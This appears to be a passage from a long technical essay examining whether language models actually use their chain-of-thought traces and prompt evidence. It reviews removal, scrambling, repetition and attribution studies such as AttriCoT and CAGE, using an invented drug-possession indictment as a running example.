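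The main experiment used eight fixed prompts and a model with half a billion parameters. Both factual questions scored zero, the three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.125, and the three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. One of the factual questions asks which country Paris is the capital of. Few models would need to reason about that, and the question contains no case evidence. A model can answer it from training, but would need the indictment to report what police found in Brooks's apartment.

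The formula may overstate how common bypass is. If disrupting the trace causes a drop of 2 and disrupting the control causes a drop of 3, the score is zero, even though disrupting the trace made the answer much less probable. The control positions include words from the question, so a model that relied equally on the question and the trace would also score zero. In one trace, the model argues that Paris must be in South America because it sounds like Paraguay. The measured answer was "Paraguay", which only the trace supports, but the score was still zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that the control substitution had a large effect in this case.

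Averaging also hides some influence. The first arithmetic problem averaged 0.08 across the layers but scored the maximum of 1 in some of them. With the full trace in view, the model assigned that problem's correct answer, 120, a log probability of about −21, which is less than one in a billion. The trace already included the calculation 40 × 3 = 120, so the measurement itself may be faulty. The experiment is an interesting pilot, but it is weak evidence that models usually bypass their traces.

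### Can repetition help without inference?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives a formal argument against the objection that answers in the removal tests may be overdetermined. Suppose a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone. Removing one sentence can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for deciding whether a review is positive.

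The argument doesn't work. If necessity is at most 1/k for k routes, a necessity of 0.1% implies *at most* 1,000 routes. The premise is also wrong, because disrupting one route doesn't change the answer if another is sufficient, so two sufficient routes are enough to bring necessity to zero. For example, if the model writes twice in its trace that Brooks is over the threshold, and either sentence is enough for it to convict him, removing one leaves the verdict unchanged.

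Sceptics' better reply is that repetition helps, but not through reasoning. Putting "47 grams" and "threshold" close together near the end of the trace might make "guilty" more likely by association, even if the model doesn't follow the argument that connects them.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, provide the best evidence for this. They had one model write a trace, then gave the trace to a second model (or the same one again) and asked for the answer. Because the trace was fixed, they could scramble it and see which of its properties mattered. They used eight pairings of models, with 1,500 examples per condition on each of the main benchmarks. For one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the results were:

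| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Question and trace with all its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Question and trace shuffled in blocks of three words | 78.3% |
| Question and trace with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Question and original trace | 84.2% |

Shuffling a trace in three-word blocks preserves little of its structure. For example, the invented sentence "Brooks had 47 grams, which is well over the threshold" would break into "Brooks had 47", "grams, which is", "well over the" and "threshold", and these pieces would be scattered through the whole trace. Traces shuffled this way still gave 83% of the accuracy gain from the original. Shuffling the sentences lost less than a point, so the order of the argument hardly affected the answering model.

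Wang and Wei checked several simpler explanations. The model might have found the answer stated in the scrambled text, so they removed every sentence that declared one, and accuracy changed by at most about half a point. When they cut more and more from the end of the trace, accuracy fell smoothly, which suggests that the useful material was spread throughout.

The researchers also removed words that the trace shared with the correct option, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing those words with words from a wrong option reduced it more, but the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time, so it wasn't just picking the option the trace mentioned most. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When the researchers scrambled the question instead of the trace, the model needed much longer blocks to recover its accuracy, so models don't tolerate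 all scrambled text equally well.

The effect was weaker in mathematics. For one pairing on hard competition problems, accuracy was 7.3% without a trace, 43.7% with three-word blocks and 76.7% with the original trace, so the blocks produced about half of the gain. Several pairings needed blocks of five words to recover half of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. A calculation may need a number, an operator and a result to stay together.

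This seriously challenges the idea that a model reads its trace as an argument, but it gives less support to the claim that the trace merely repeats the evidence. Scrambling a trace keeps any conclusions the model reached while writing it, and removing declarations of the answer leaves intermediate results in place. If a model had worked out that Brooks was 19 grams over the threshold, "19 grams over" could survive as a block. Wang and Wei study only how a finished trace affects the answer, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefit comes from repeated facts or new conclusions. To find out, one could scramble a trace made up entirely of restatements and measure how much of the gain remained.

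### An unused trace and unused evidence

The studies give good reason to think that a model's answer often doesn't depend on a particular sentence of its trace, and on some tasks depends little on the whole trace. But the claim that the model didn't use the evidence goes further. To test it, researchers would have to remove the evidence from the prompt, and these experiments generally left it in.

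The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the two claims can differ. On medical exam questions, removing a sentence from its trace changed the answer 1.7% of the time, and 89% of the sentences were each enough to recover the answer on their own. By these tests, its traces were almost entirely dispensable. Yet it answered 93% of the questions correctly, and unless it had memorised them, it could hardly have done so without using the facts they contained. The prompts for both tests included the question, so the model could reread those facts each time.

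Inserting an error raises a similar problem. Suppose a researcher changes "47 grams" to "27 grams" in the Brooks trace, which puts him below the threshold, and the model still convicts him. The model may have ignored the quantity, or it may have read the correct quantity in the indictment and disregarded the error. In the second case, the unchanged verdict is a sign that it used the evidence well.

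The tests differ in how much they leave for the model to fall back on:

| Test | What changes | What remains | Single removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* | One sentence of the trace | The question and every other sentence | Yes |
| Saffarini | One step, corrupted or deleted | The other steps | Yes, where the step restates a fact |
| Lanham and colleagues, early answering | Everything after a cut | The question and the earlier sentences | No |
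| Lanham and colleagues, inserted mistakes | One sentence, after which the model writes the rest again | The question and the earlier sentences | Yes, where the sentence restates a fact |
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Internal activity across the whole trace | The question | No |
| Wang and Wei | The order of words or sentences | The question and all the words of the trace | No |

The most striking figures, such as GPT-5.4's 0.1%, come from single removal. Early answering avoids part of the problem when the cut comes before the first sentence, because the model then has no trace to use. It still has the question, however. If a model gave the same verdict on Brooks without a trace, a judge would have good reason not to treat the trace as an explanation. The 47 grams could still have determined the verdict, because the model could have read the quantity in the indictment.

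## The case that restating evidence is a way of using it

The opposing view is that restating evidence is a way of using it. The Brooks indictment contains many details, and when a model writes "he had 47 grams", it selects one of them and puts it where the model can draw on it in later sentences. On this view, the near-diagonal pattern in the court cases shows the first step of the model's reasoning and doesn't rule out further steps.

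A second copy of a fact might also be more useful than the first because of how the model processes text. Suppose the indictment gives the 47 grams first and the 28-gram threshold later. The model computes the vectors for each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for "47 grams" can't reflect the threshold. When the model writes the quantity again in its trace, it computes new vectors that can reflect the whole indictment.

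### Repeating the prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this idea by giving seven models each prompt twice in a row. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many reductions. On a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length doesn't explain the gains.

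The advantage mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. Repeating the prompt then improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They say they expected this, because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. If they are right, the trace already supplies the second copy. But they didn't test this explanation, and reasoning might solve the same problems in another way. One could check by preventing the model from restating the prompt in its trace and seeing whether repeating the prompt in the input helps again.

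Repetition doesn't always help. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on prompts that stated the same question one, three or five times. Accuracy never changed by more than four percentage points, and it often fell slightly. But these prompts repeated only the question, so they didn't give the model a second copy of the evidence.

### Copying evidence out of a long prompt

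A restatement can give a model the evidence it needs without the original text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.6% without the essays and 35.5% with 26,250 tokens of them. The researchers then had the model recite the relevant facts and gave it a fresh prompt containing only its recitation and the question. Accuracy rose to 66.7%. The new prompt did not include the original facts, so the model must have worked from its recitation.

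The recitation test discarded the long text, but a normal trace keeps it in the prompt. Some of the gain came from discarding that text. When Du and colleagues put the facts directly before the question but left 30,000 tokens of blank space ahead of the facts, accuracy still fell by as much as 20%. Moving a fact closer to the question may therefore help less than the recitation result suggests.

Copying can also be harder than the sceptic assumes. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of keys and their values. Some prompts named the key to look up, while others posed a mathematical problem whose answer was the key. The models solved the problems reliably but found the right value much less often than when the prompt named the key. Even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the start of its entry partway through the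 trace, the models often made up the value. One of the five was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which produced the masking results in the court cases. If it has the same difficulty with an indictment, copying the facts at the start of the trace would be sensible, because the model could then use that copy once its reasoning had made the original harder to retrieve.

Whitecross and Rahimi then trained two models to copy evidence word for word whenever they needed it. During copying, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the prompt or the earlier trace. On problems that require a calculation and then a lookup, one model's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The training included practice on this kind of problem, so copying can't explain the whole gain. But both models improved by 16 to 18 points on a separate long-context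 benchmark.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found a related pattern, in which written answers that copied more from the supplied documents contained fewer claims that the documents didn't support. This is only a correlation, although the researchers used it to design a training method.

### Echoes at the start of a trace

*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of restatement in reasoning traces. Reasoning models often begin with something like "Okay, let me see. The problem is asking for the radius", which the researchers call an echo of the prompt. They detected echoes in 71–86% of the GSM8K traces from three open models.

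The detector is a small classifier that decides whether a trace opens with an echo. It takes two vectors from a separate model, one representing the question and the other the first 32 words of the trace. GPT-4.1 labelled the training examples, and people who reviewed 200 labels agreed with over 96% of them. On traces held back from training, the classifier was right 91.2% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.963, which means it scores a random trace with an echo higher than a random trace without one about 96% of the time. The 71–86% could be off by several points, but echoes are clearly common.

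To measure how an echo affects the probability of a trace, the researchers use the average log probability per token,

L(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where x is the prompt, y is the trace and |y| is its length in tokens. The echo likelihood gap is

ΔL = L(full trace) − L(trace without its echo).

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 1,319 GSM8K problems, the mean gap was 2.52 for traces with correct answers and 2.44 for traces with wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant in a regression that controls for the length of the echo, but it is small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 0.8 within each group.

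The gap can be positive even if the echo did nothing for the reasoning. An echo copies text that the model can see, so its tokens are easy to predict and raise the trace's average log probability. Suppose a trace has 50 tokens of echo with a log probability of −0.1 each and 50 tokens of reasoning with −1 each. Its average is −0.55. Without the echo the average is −1, so the gap is 0.45 although the reasoning has the same probability in both cases.

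Hao and colleagues therefore also ran a more informative fixed-trace test, which masks the echo and compares the probability of the remaining reasoning with and without it. The echo made the later text more probable, by 1.14 per token in correct traces and 1.29 in wrong ones. So the later text depends on the echo, but it depended more strongly when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that echoes may strengthen the model's confidence in flawed reasoning too.

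The removed text was also probably not all restatement. The removed openings averaged 219 tokens, but in the researchers' fine-tuning data, traces with echoes were on average only 39 tokens longer than traces without them. One of their examples is a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three for breakfast. The researchers report that the model's later attention to the echo concentrated on key details, including "16", "3" and "13". The supposed echo already contained an inference, because 13 isn't in the problem and is the result of 16 − 3.

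The published figures aren't quite consistent either. The researchers count 334 traces without an echo and say the gap for these traces is zero by definition. If the averages included those zeros, the standard deviation for correct traces would be at least 1.39, but they report 0.78.

### Attention to the opening

The attention result looks like better support for the opposing view. Hao and colleagues measured attention from a trace's tokens to its opening and to the original question. In layers 7–18 of the model's 32, the opening received 14.45% of the attention in correct traces and 11.58% in wrong ones, a difference of about 2.9 percentage points. Attention to the original question differed by only 0.66 points. They conclude that the echo refocuses the model on the problem, so that it works from its own restatement. The difference in attention to the opening remained when they used a fixed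 opening of 32, 64 or 128 tokens, so it doesn't depend on estimating where each echo ends.

This is a correlation, and easier problems could produce both more attention to the opening and more correct answers. A more serious difficulty appears when the researchers divide the traces by whether they contain an echo, which they do for the last layer only:

| Attention to the opening, last layer | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
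|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with an echo | 13.74% | 10.46% | 3.28 points |
| Trace without an echo | 13.28% | 9.87% | 3.41 points |

Correct traces attend more to their openings than wrong traces do, and the difference is just as large when the opening contains no echo. An echo is associated with only about half a point of extra attention. Restatement therefore doesn't seem to be what separates correct from wrong traces here. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for layers 7–18, where the result might be different.

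Length could explain some of the pattern. If a model spread its attention evenly over its trace, the token at position 100 would give half its attention to a 50-token opening, while the token at position 500 would give it only a tenth. The average also includes the opening's own tokens, which can attend only to the question and to each other, and which make up a larger share of a short trace. If wrong traces tend to be longer, their length alone would lower their scores.

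Attention to repeated text isn't always a sign of useful work. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that when models get stuck repeating themselves, their attention to the latest text rises abnormally as that text fills with repetitions. This makes further repetition more likely.

### Intervening on failed traces

Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment that goes beyond correlation. They took GSM8K traces that had led to wrong answers, cut each one in half, and had the model continue from the first half, either directly or after they inserted the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". Both conditions used the same question, first half of the trace, decoding settings and random seed.

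R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the correct answer in 15.85% of cases when it continued without the phrase and in 26.22% when it continued after it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 21.34% and 29.27%. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no reasoning training, scored 10.56% in both conditions.

The researchers don't say how many traces they used. The percentages for both reasoning models are consistent with 164 traces each (26 and 43 correct answers for one, 35 and 48 for the other). If we assume that number and treat the two conditions as independent, the gains are about 2.3 and 1.7 standard errors. That would be decent evidence of a gain for the first model and weaker evidence for the second, though comparing the same traces in both conditions could make the test more precise.

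The experiment shows that inserting the phrase can correct a failing trace, but not that a restatement does, because the phrase contains no fact from the question and only prompts the model to look again. The researchers observed that the continuations went back to the original quantities, but a model that stopped to check its arithmetic might have improved as well. Inserting "now I need to check my calculation again:" would have been a useful control. The researchers also started only from failures, so they didn't measure how often the same interruption would lead to a wrong answer in a trace that was heading for the right one.

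In a separate test, the researchers added a similar reminder followed by the whole question, so the trace did include a restatement. On two sets of competition problems, this worked better than adding generic words such as "So" or "Hmm". This result comes closer to supporting the opposing view, but the researchers added the reminder and the question together, so either could have caused the improvement.

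### Training models to echo

The researchers then fine-tuned three models on worked solutions from a larger model. One version of each solution opened with an echo, and the other omitted the echo but was meant to keep the same reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, with echoes | GSM8K, without | MathQA, with echoes | MathQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 90.3% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
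| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

MathQA is a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Echoes helped in five of the six comparisons, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored higher on GSM8K after training without them. The GSM8K scores count only answers in an exact format. With more lenient matching, that model scored 79.7% with echoes and 79.5% without, so formatting may explain some of the apparent loss from training with echoes. At best, echoes made no difference to this model on the task it was trained for.

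All of these tasks are mathematical. A school word problem is short and the solution needs nearly every number in it, so repeating the whole question is a reasonable way to start. An indictment contains disputed claims and details that may not matter, and a model that repeats all of them hasn't selected anything. The influence of fact-retrieval sentences in the court cases suggests that restatement could matter there too, but that category also included recalled law.

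### Recalled facts and meaningless filler

If restating evidence improves an answer, the improvement might come from the content of the restatement or from writing more text before answering. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated these possibilities for factual questions that models had to answer from memory. Most of the questions were simple, such as which company makes a given product, so there was little to work out, but reasoning still made the models more accurate.

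Researchers replaced the trace of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The researchers conclude that the model can use extra tokens for computation regardless of their content, although the benefit declined when the filler became very long.

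This is a problem for anyone who compares a model's answers with and without a trace and credits the restatements for the improvement. In one published example, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Its trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search it couldn't run, but it then gave the correct year, which it had got wrong without reasoning. It also gave the correct year after filler of the same length. Leviathan and colleagues got no benefit from padding their prompts, so the effect may depend on the model having learned to reason, or on the filler being in the trace.

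The content of the traces also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues had a model list the facts in each trace and remove any that only restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either as extra context with reasoning switched off or in place of its trace. For comparison, they gave it filler of similar length, such as repetitions of "There is no factual information in the context." The facts helped considerably more than the filler in both conditions. In one example, a list of the first nine kings of Nepal helped the model name the tenth.

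Errors in the trace also carried over to the answer. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of traces whose recalled facts were all accurate, but for only 26.4% of those with an error. Harder questions probably cause both recall errors and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The difference shrank but didn't disappear. This fits the view that models draw on what they have written. If they do, the trace's garbled account of the 28-gram threshold in the Brooks case could be a source of error.

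These results support the opposing view only by analogy, because the facts came from the model's memory and the researchers deliberately removed the restatements. The same design could test restatements directly. With reasoning switched off, one could add the restatements from the Brooks trace to the indictment and compare the verdicts with those given when filler of equal length is added instead.

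### A better answer and a particular inference

Repetition can help a model answer, so not every restatement is idle. This is well supported when a prompt is repeated and the model answers without reasoning, and when a model recites evidence from a long text. The results for echoes in mathematical reasoning traces are suggestive.

But these experiments mostly measure accuracy across many questions, while a judge wants to know whether the model used a particular fact to reach a particular conclusion. If restating the indictment made a model's verdicts more accurate, the improvement might have come from the extra computation or from a second pass over the paraphernalia evidence, without the model ever comparing the 47 grams with the threshold. Even if it wrote "that is 19 grams over the threshold" directly after restating the quantity, it could have taken the 47 grams from either its own sentence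 or the indictment. To show that the model used the quantity in that inference, a researcher has to change or remove the quantity and see whether the inference changes.

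## Why removing one copy of a fact misleads

Suppose a researcher deletes the quantity, 47 grams, from the Brooks indictment, keeps the trace as the model wrote it, and finds that a later inference is almost as probable as before. A sceptic would conclude that the inference never depended on the quantity. Someone who thinks models work from their restatements would reply that the model read the quantity in its own trace. Running the same test on more cases won't decide between these views, because both predict the same result.

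### Two routes from a fact to an inference

A source fact can reach an inference in two ways:

- source fact → inference
- source fact → restatement → inference

The model takes the direct route if it reads "47 grams" in the indictment while writing "that is 19 grams over the threshold". It can also take a longer route, copying the quantity into its trace as "he had 47 grams" and later subtracting the 28-gram threshold from that copy.

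Masking the source fact while keeping the trace fixed measures only the fact's direct effect. The model can still read "he had 47 grams" in the trace and do the subtraction.

The restatement has no such backup. In an invented example, the model gives "47" a probability of 0.95 after "he had" when the indictment includes the quantity. Without the quantity, dozens of amounts would fit, and the probability of "47" drops to 0.02. Its log probability falls by about 3.9, or 0.77 per token if the sentence has five tokens. If the log probability of the inference falls by only 0.1 per token, the restatement's score is nearly eight times as large. A heat map would then show a bright square for the restatement and a dim one for the inference, as in the court cases, even if the model had worked out the inference from the quantity.

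The size of the drop also depends on how hard the detail is to guess. If the indictment no longer mentioned that police had a warrant, the model might well still write that they had one, since police usually need one to search an apartment. That sentence would get a low score even if the model had originally copied it. A bright square therefore marks a detail that the model copied and couldn't easily have guessed, but it doesn't show whether the model used that detail.

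Masking the restatement instead also weakens the inference only slightly, because the model can still read the quantity in the indictment.

### Four conditions instead of two

To find out whether either copy could have supported the inference, a researcher needs to measure its probability in four conditions. These invented figures give the mean log probability per token of "that is 19 grams over the threshold":

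| | Restatement present | Restatement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Source fact present | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Source fact removed | −0.6 | −2.9 |

A mean log probability of −0.5 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.61. Removing only the fact lowers this to 0.55, removing only the restatement lowers it to 0.50, and removing both lowers it to about 0.055.

On the log scale, removing the fact alone has an effect of 0.1 and removing the restatement alone has an effect of 0.2. If the two sentences contributed independently, removing both would have an effect of 0.3. The joint effect is 2.4, and the difference between the two figures is the interaction:

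interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects = 2.4 − (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.1.

A positive interaction means the copies can substitute for each other. Here the interaction makes up almost 90% of the joint effect, and removing only one copy measures none of it.

One can also ask how much credit each copy deserves. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect by considering every order in which one could remove the items. If the researcher removes the fact first, that has an effect of 0.1, and removing the restatement then has a further effect of 2.3. In the other order, removing the restatement has an effect of 0.2 and removing the fact has a further effect of 2.2. Averaging over the two orders gives

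fact: (0.1 + 2.2) / 2 = 1.15

restatement: (0.2 + 2.3) / 2 = 1.25,

and the two values add up to 2.4.

Shapley values recover the size of the effect, but they hide how the copies work together. Compare three invented cases, each of which starts from −0.5 with both copies present:

| | Either copy is enough | Neither copy matters much | The model needs both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removed | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
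| Restatement removed | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Both removed | −2.9 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Joint effect | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Interaction | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Shapley value of the fact | 1.15 | 0.1 | 1.15 |
| Shapley value of the restatement | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

The middle column might describe a vaguer inference, such as "he was probably selling it", which the model could write from the charge and the paraphernalia alone. Single removal gives the same two scores there as when either copy is enough, so the scores don't show whether the inference depends heavily on the quantity or hardly at all.

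In the last column, the model might take the quantity from its own sentence but rely on it only after comparing it with the indictment. Removing either copy then has nearly the same effect as removing both, so single removal detects the use. The two single effects add up to 4.5, which overstates the joint effect of 2.4. The Shapley values are the same as when either copy is enough, so reporting only those values hides whether the model needs both copies or just one.

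A judge would mostly care about the joint effect, because she wants to know whether the quantity mattered and cares little where the model read it. The interaction explains why an earlier test that removed only one copy might have found no effect. Bogdan and colleagues anticipated this when they warned that several earlier sentences might each be enough to produce a later one.

Real traces often contain more than two copies of a fact, which makes the problem worse than in this example. In the trace that JeaniceK and colleagues published, sentence 24 begins "While the amount is over the threshold". The indictment and sentences 3 and 19 had already made this point. Three copies give eight combinations to test. If any one copy is enough, only removing all three has a large effect. The single removals in the court cases covered four of the eight combinations, counting the original text, but not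 the removal of all three.

### Fitting a linear equation to the trace

Attribution methods turn removals like these into scores for many pairs of sentences at once, so they inherit the problem. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce one called AttriCoT. It divides the prompt and the model's output into units. In a mathematics prompt, each sentence is a unit, and in the trace, each block of text between blank lines is one. For each unit of the output, AttriCoT then fits the equation

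log probability = Σₛ αₛ I(xₛ) + Σₖ βₖ I(yₖ) + γ + u,

where the xₛ are the units of the prompt and the yₖ are the earlier units of the output. I(·) is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the researcher has removed it. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γ is a constant, and u stands for influences from outside the text. In practice, the researchers average the log probability over the tokens of the target unit, as in the examples above.

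The default version estimates the coefficients by removing one unit at a time and leaving everything else in place. The model processes each shortened text once, which gives a new log probability for every remaining output unit. This takes S + T passes for S prompt units and T output units. The software then runs a linear regression for each target.

In this version, each regression coefficient equals the drop in log probability from removing that unit alone. For any target, the original text and the single removals provide exactly as many distinct observations as there are unknowns. The researchers added no penalty on large coefficients in their experiments, so the equation fits those observations perfectly.

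In the invented example, AttriCoT would therefore give the fact 0.1 and the restatement 0.2. The fitted equation would predict that removing both lowers the log probability to −0.8. The true figure is −2.9, and the error of 2.1 is the interaction, which the equation has no term for. Someone reading the small scores for each copy would conclude that the quantity hardly mattered.

More data wouldn't fully fix this. Fitting the same equation to all four conditions by least squares gives coefficients of 1.15 and 1.25, the same as the Shapley values. But the equation then predicts a log probability of +0.025 with both copies present, which would mean a probability above one. It would also give the same coefficients for the case where the model needs both copies. Adding a term that equals 1 when at least one copy is present would be a better fix. Wei and colleagues say such Boolean terms are possible,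 and list the linear equation and the one-at-a-time removals among their work's limitations.

They also tested a variant with twice as many removals. Each additional removal takes out two units, which the software picks at random. A text of 60 units has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs, and the variant tests 60 of them, so any given pair, such as the 47 grams and its restatement, has about a 3.4% chance of being tested. A tested pair supplies only one of the 120 observations in a regression that still has no interaction term. The variant never removes three units together, so it could not show the effect of removing all three copies of the threshold claim.

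### AttriCoT's gains on its own test

To compare methods, Wei and colleagues rank the units before each target by each method's scores, then remove the top-ranked unit, the top two, and so on up to 20% of the units. They plot the drop in the target's log probability and measure the area under the curve. A larger area means the method ranked influential units higher. These results are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model used for the masking results in the court cases. The comparison method is the masking score from *Thought Anchors*, adapted to the same units and without the logarithm that the original paper applies to the KL divergence.

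| Questions | *Thought Anchors* masking | AttriCoT | AttriCoT with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 195.6 | 231.0 | 232.4 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 234.9 | 265.5 | 265.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 223.2 | 253.5 | 254.4 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 149.2 | 166.8 | 167.4 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 273.7 | 277.1 | 277.7 |

Across the four models in the study, AttriCoT's area was 3% to 21% larger on the first four sets of questions. On ZebraLogic, it ranged from 0.2% smaller to 3.7% larger.

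The comparison's design somewhat favours AttriCoT. Both AttriCoT's scores and the test measure drops in the log probability of the text the model wrote. The masking score uses KL divergence, which isn't limited to that text and doesn't show whether the text became more or less likely. AttriCoT's gains on this measure are real, but they don't show that it reflects the model's reasoning more accurately.

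The test removes the top-ranked units together, so a method could score well for finding both copies of a fact. But when there are 60 earlier units, the test stops at the top 12. If the copies' scores of 0.1 and 0.2 are too low to put both in that group, the curve never shows the effect of removing them together.

Adding pairs increased the area by about 1% at most. This might be because redundancy is rare in these traces, or because the variant seldom tested the redundant pairs.

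On GSM8K, the masking score did better for all four models when the researchers left out the logarithm. For Qwen3-8B, the area rose from 99 to 161. JeaniceK and colleagues used the logarithm, so their heat maps for the court cases might have looked different without it.

Wei and colleagues also use their scores to study when a model relies on the prompt. For each unit of the output, they divide the average score of the prompt's units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio starts high, falls over roughly the first 20–40% of the output, and peaks again between the middle and 80% of the way through. They suggest that the model first reformulates the problem, then builds on its own reasoning, and finally returns to the prompt to check its answer. They say they have not yet corroborated these interpretations.

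The high ratio at the start fits the early restatement seen in the court cases. The fall is harder to interpret, because restatement alone could cause it. Once the trace contains a copy of a fact, removing the original has less effect, so the ratio falls even if the model depends on that fact as much as before. A low ratio in the middle of the Brooks trace would therefore not show that the model had stopped using the indictment.

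### Passing influence back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that earlier methods score only the prompt's direct influence on each generated sentence and discard the influence of generated sentences on one another. Their framework, CAGE, includes both, so it also covers the prompt's indirect influence through earlier sentences in the trace.

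CAGE starts from the scores of some existing attribution method, which could be the drop in log probability when one removes a sentence. It sets every negative score to zero, then divides the scores that point to each generated sentence by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to one. If A is the matrix of these direct shares, the matrix of total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …,

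where I is the identity matrix. The term A contains the direct influence, A² contains the influence that passes through one sentence on the way, and so on. The series ends because influence can only run forwards through the text.

Another way to picture this is as a random walk backwards from the inference. Each step goes to an earlier sentence, chosen with probability equal to its share, and the walk stops when it reaches a sentence in the prompt. A prompt sentence's final score is the probability that the walk ends there.

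Take some invented shares for the Brooks inference. It gets 0.1 from the source fact, 0.2 from the restatement, and 0.7 from the sentence in the indictment that gives the threshold. The restatement gets 0.9 from the source fact and 0.1 from the rest of the indictment. The source fact's total score is then

0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28,

nearly three times its direct share. The restatement has no score in the final result, because CAGE reports only the prompt. CAGE thus credits the source for what its copy does, which is closer to the judge's question than two separate scores would be.

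But CAGE can't recover an effect that the original scores missed. Suppose those shares were drops in log probability from single removals, and that removing the fact and the restatement together would produce a drop of 2.4. CAGE would still pass 0.2 back along the graph, which is too low. With the joint drop of 2.4 and the threshold's 0.7, the quantity would account for about 77% of the influence instead of 28%.

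Multiplying the shares also assumes that the restatement passed on the same content it took from the fact, which may not be true. For example, sentence 19 of the Brooks trace may depend on sentence 3 because both begin "The prosecution says", while sentence 3 depends on the indictment for its legal content. CAGE would multiply the two shares and count the indictment's content as an influence on sentence 19, even if only the stock phrase had carried over.

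One of the published examples could have this problem. Walker and Ewetz gave a model five claims and asked it to list three, and it listed claims 2, 3 and 5. When they asked what had influenced the last two items, CAGE assigned some credit to claim 2. They take this as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already listed, to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but each item on a list also follows the format of the item before it. The second item may have depended on the first for its format, and the first certainly depended on claim 2 for its content, so multiplying the two links would give claim 2 some credit even without such tracking.

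Another limitation is that the shares always add up to one, whether an inference depends strongly on the evidence or barely depends on anything. CAGE can rank the sentences of an indictment by their influence on a given inference, but its scores can't show that the evidence as a whole made little difference.

Setting negative scores to zero is especially awkward for court cases. If the model wrote "so he is probably guilty", removing Brooks's explanation about buying in bulk would probably make that sentence more likely, so CAGE would give the explanation a direct share of zero, even though the model might have weighed it carefully and found it unconvincing. Walker and Ewetz recognise that negative scores can carry information, but they say that passing them through the graph makes the results unstable and that the framework did worse when they relaxed either rule.

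They tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods to supply the original scores. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of multi-step arithmetic questions and counted how many of the needed sentences received 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. When the scores came from removing sentences from the prompt of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the proportion of needed sentences within that range rose from 26% to 44%, so more than half still fell outside it.

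In another test, the researchers removed prompt sentences cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic questions and in all 40 reported for the larger models on two other tasks, with average improvements of 16% and 11%. These results suggest that scores should include influence through generated text.

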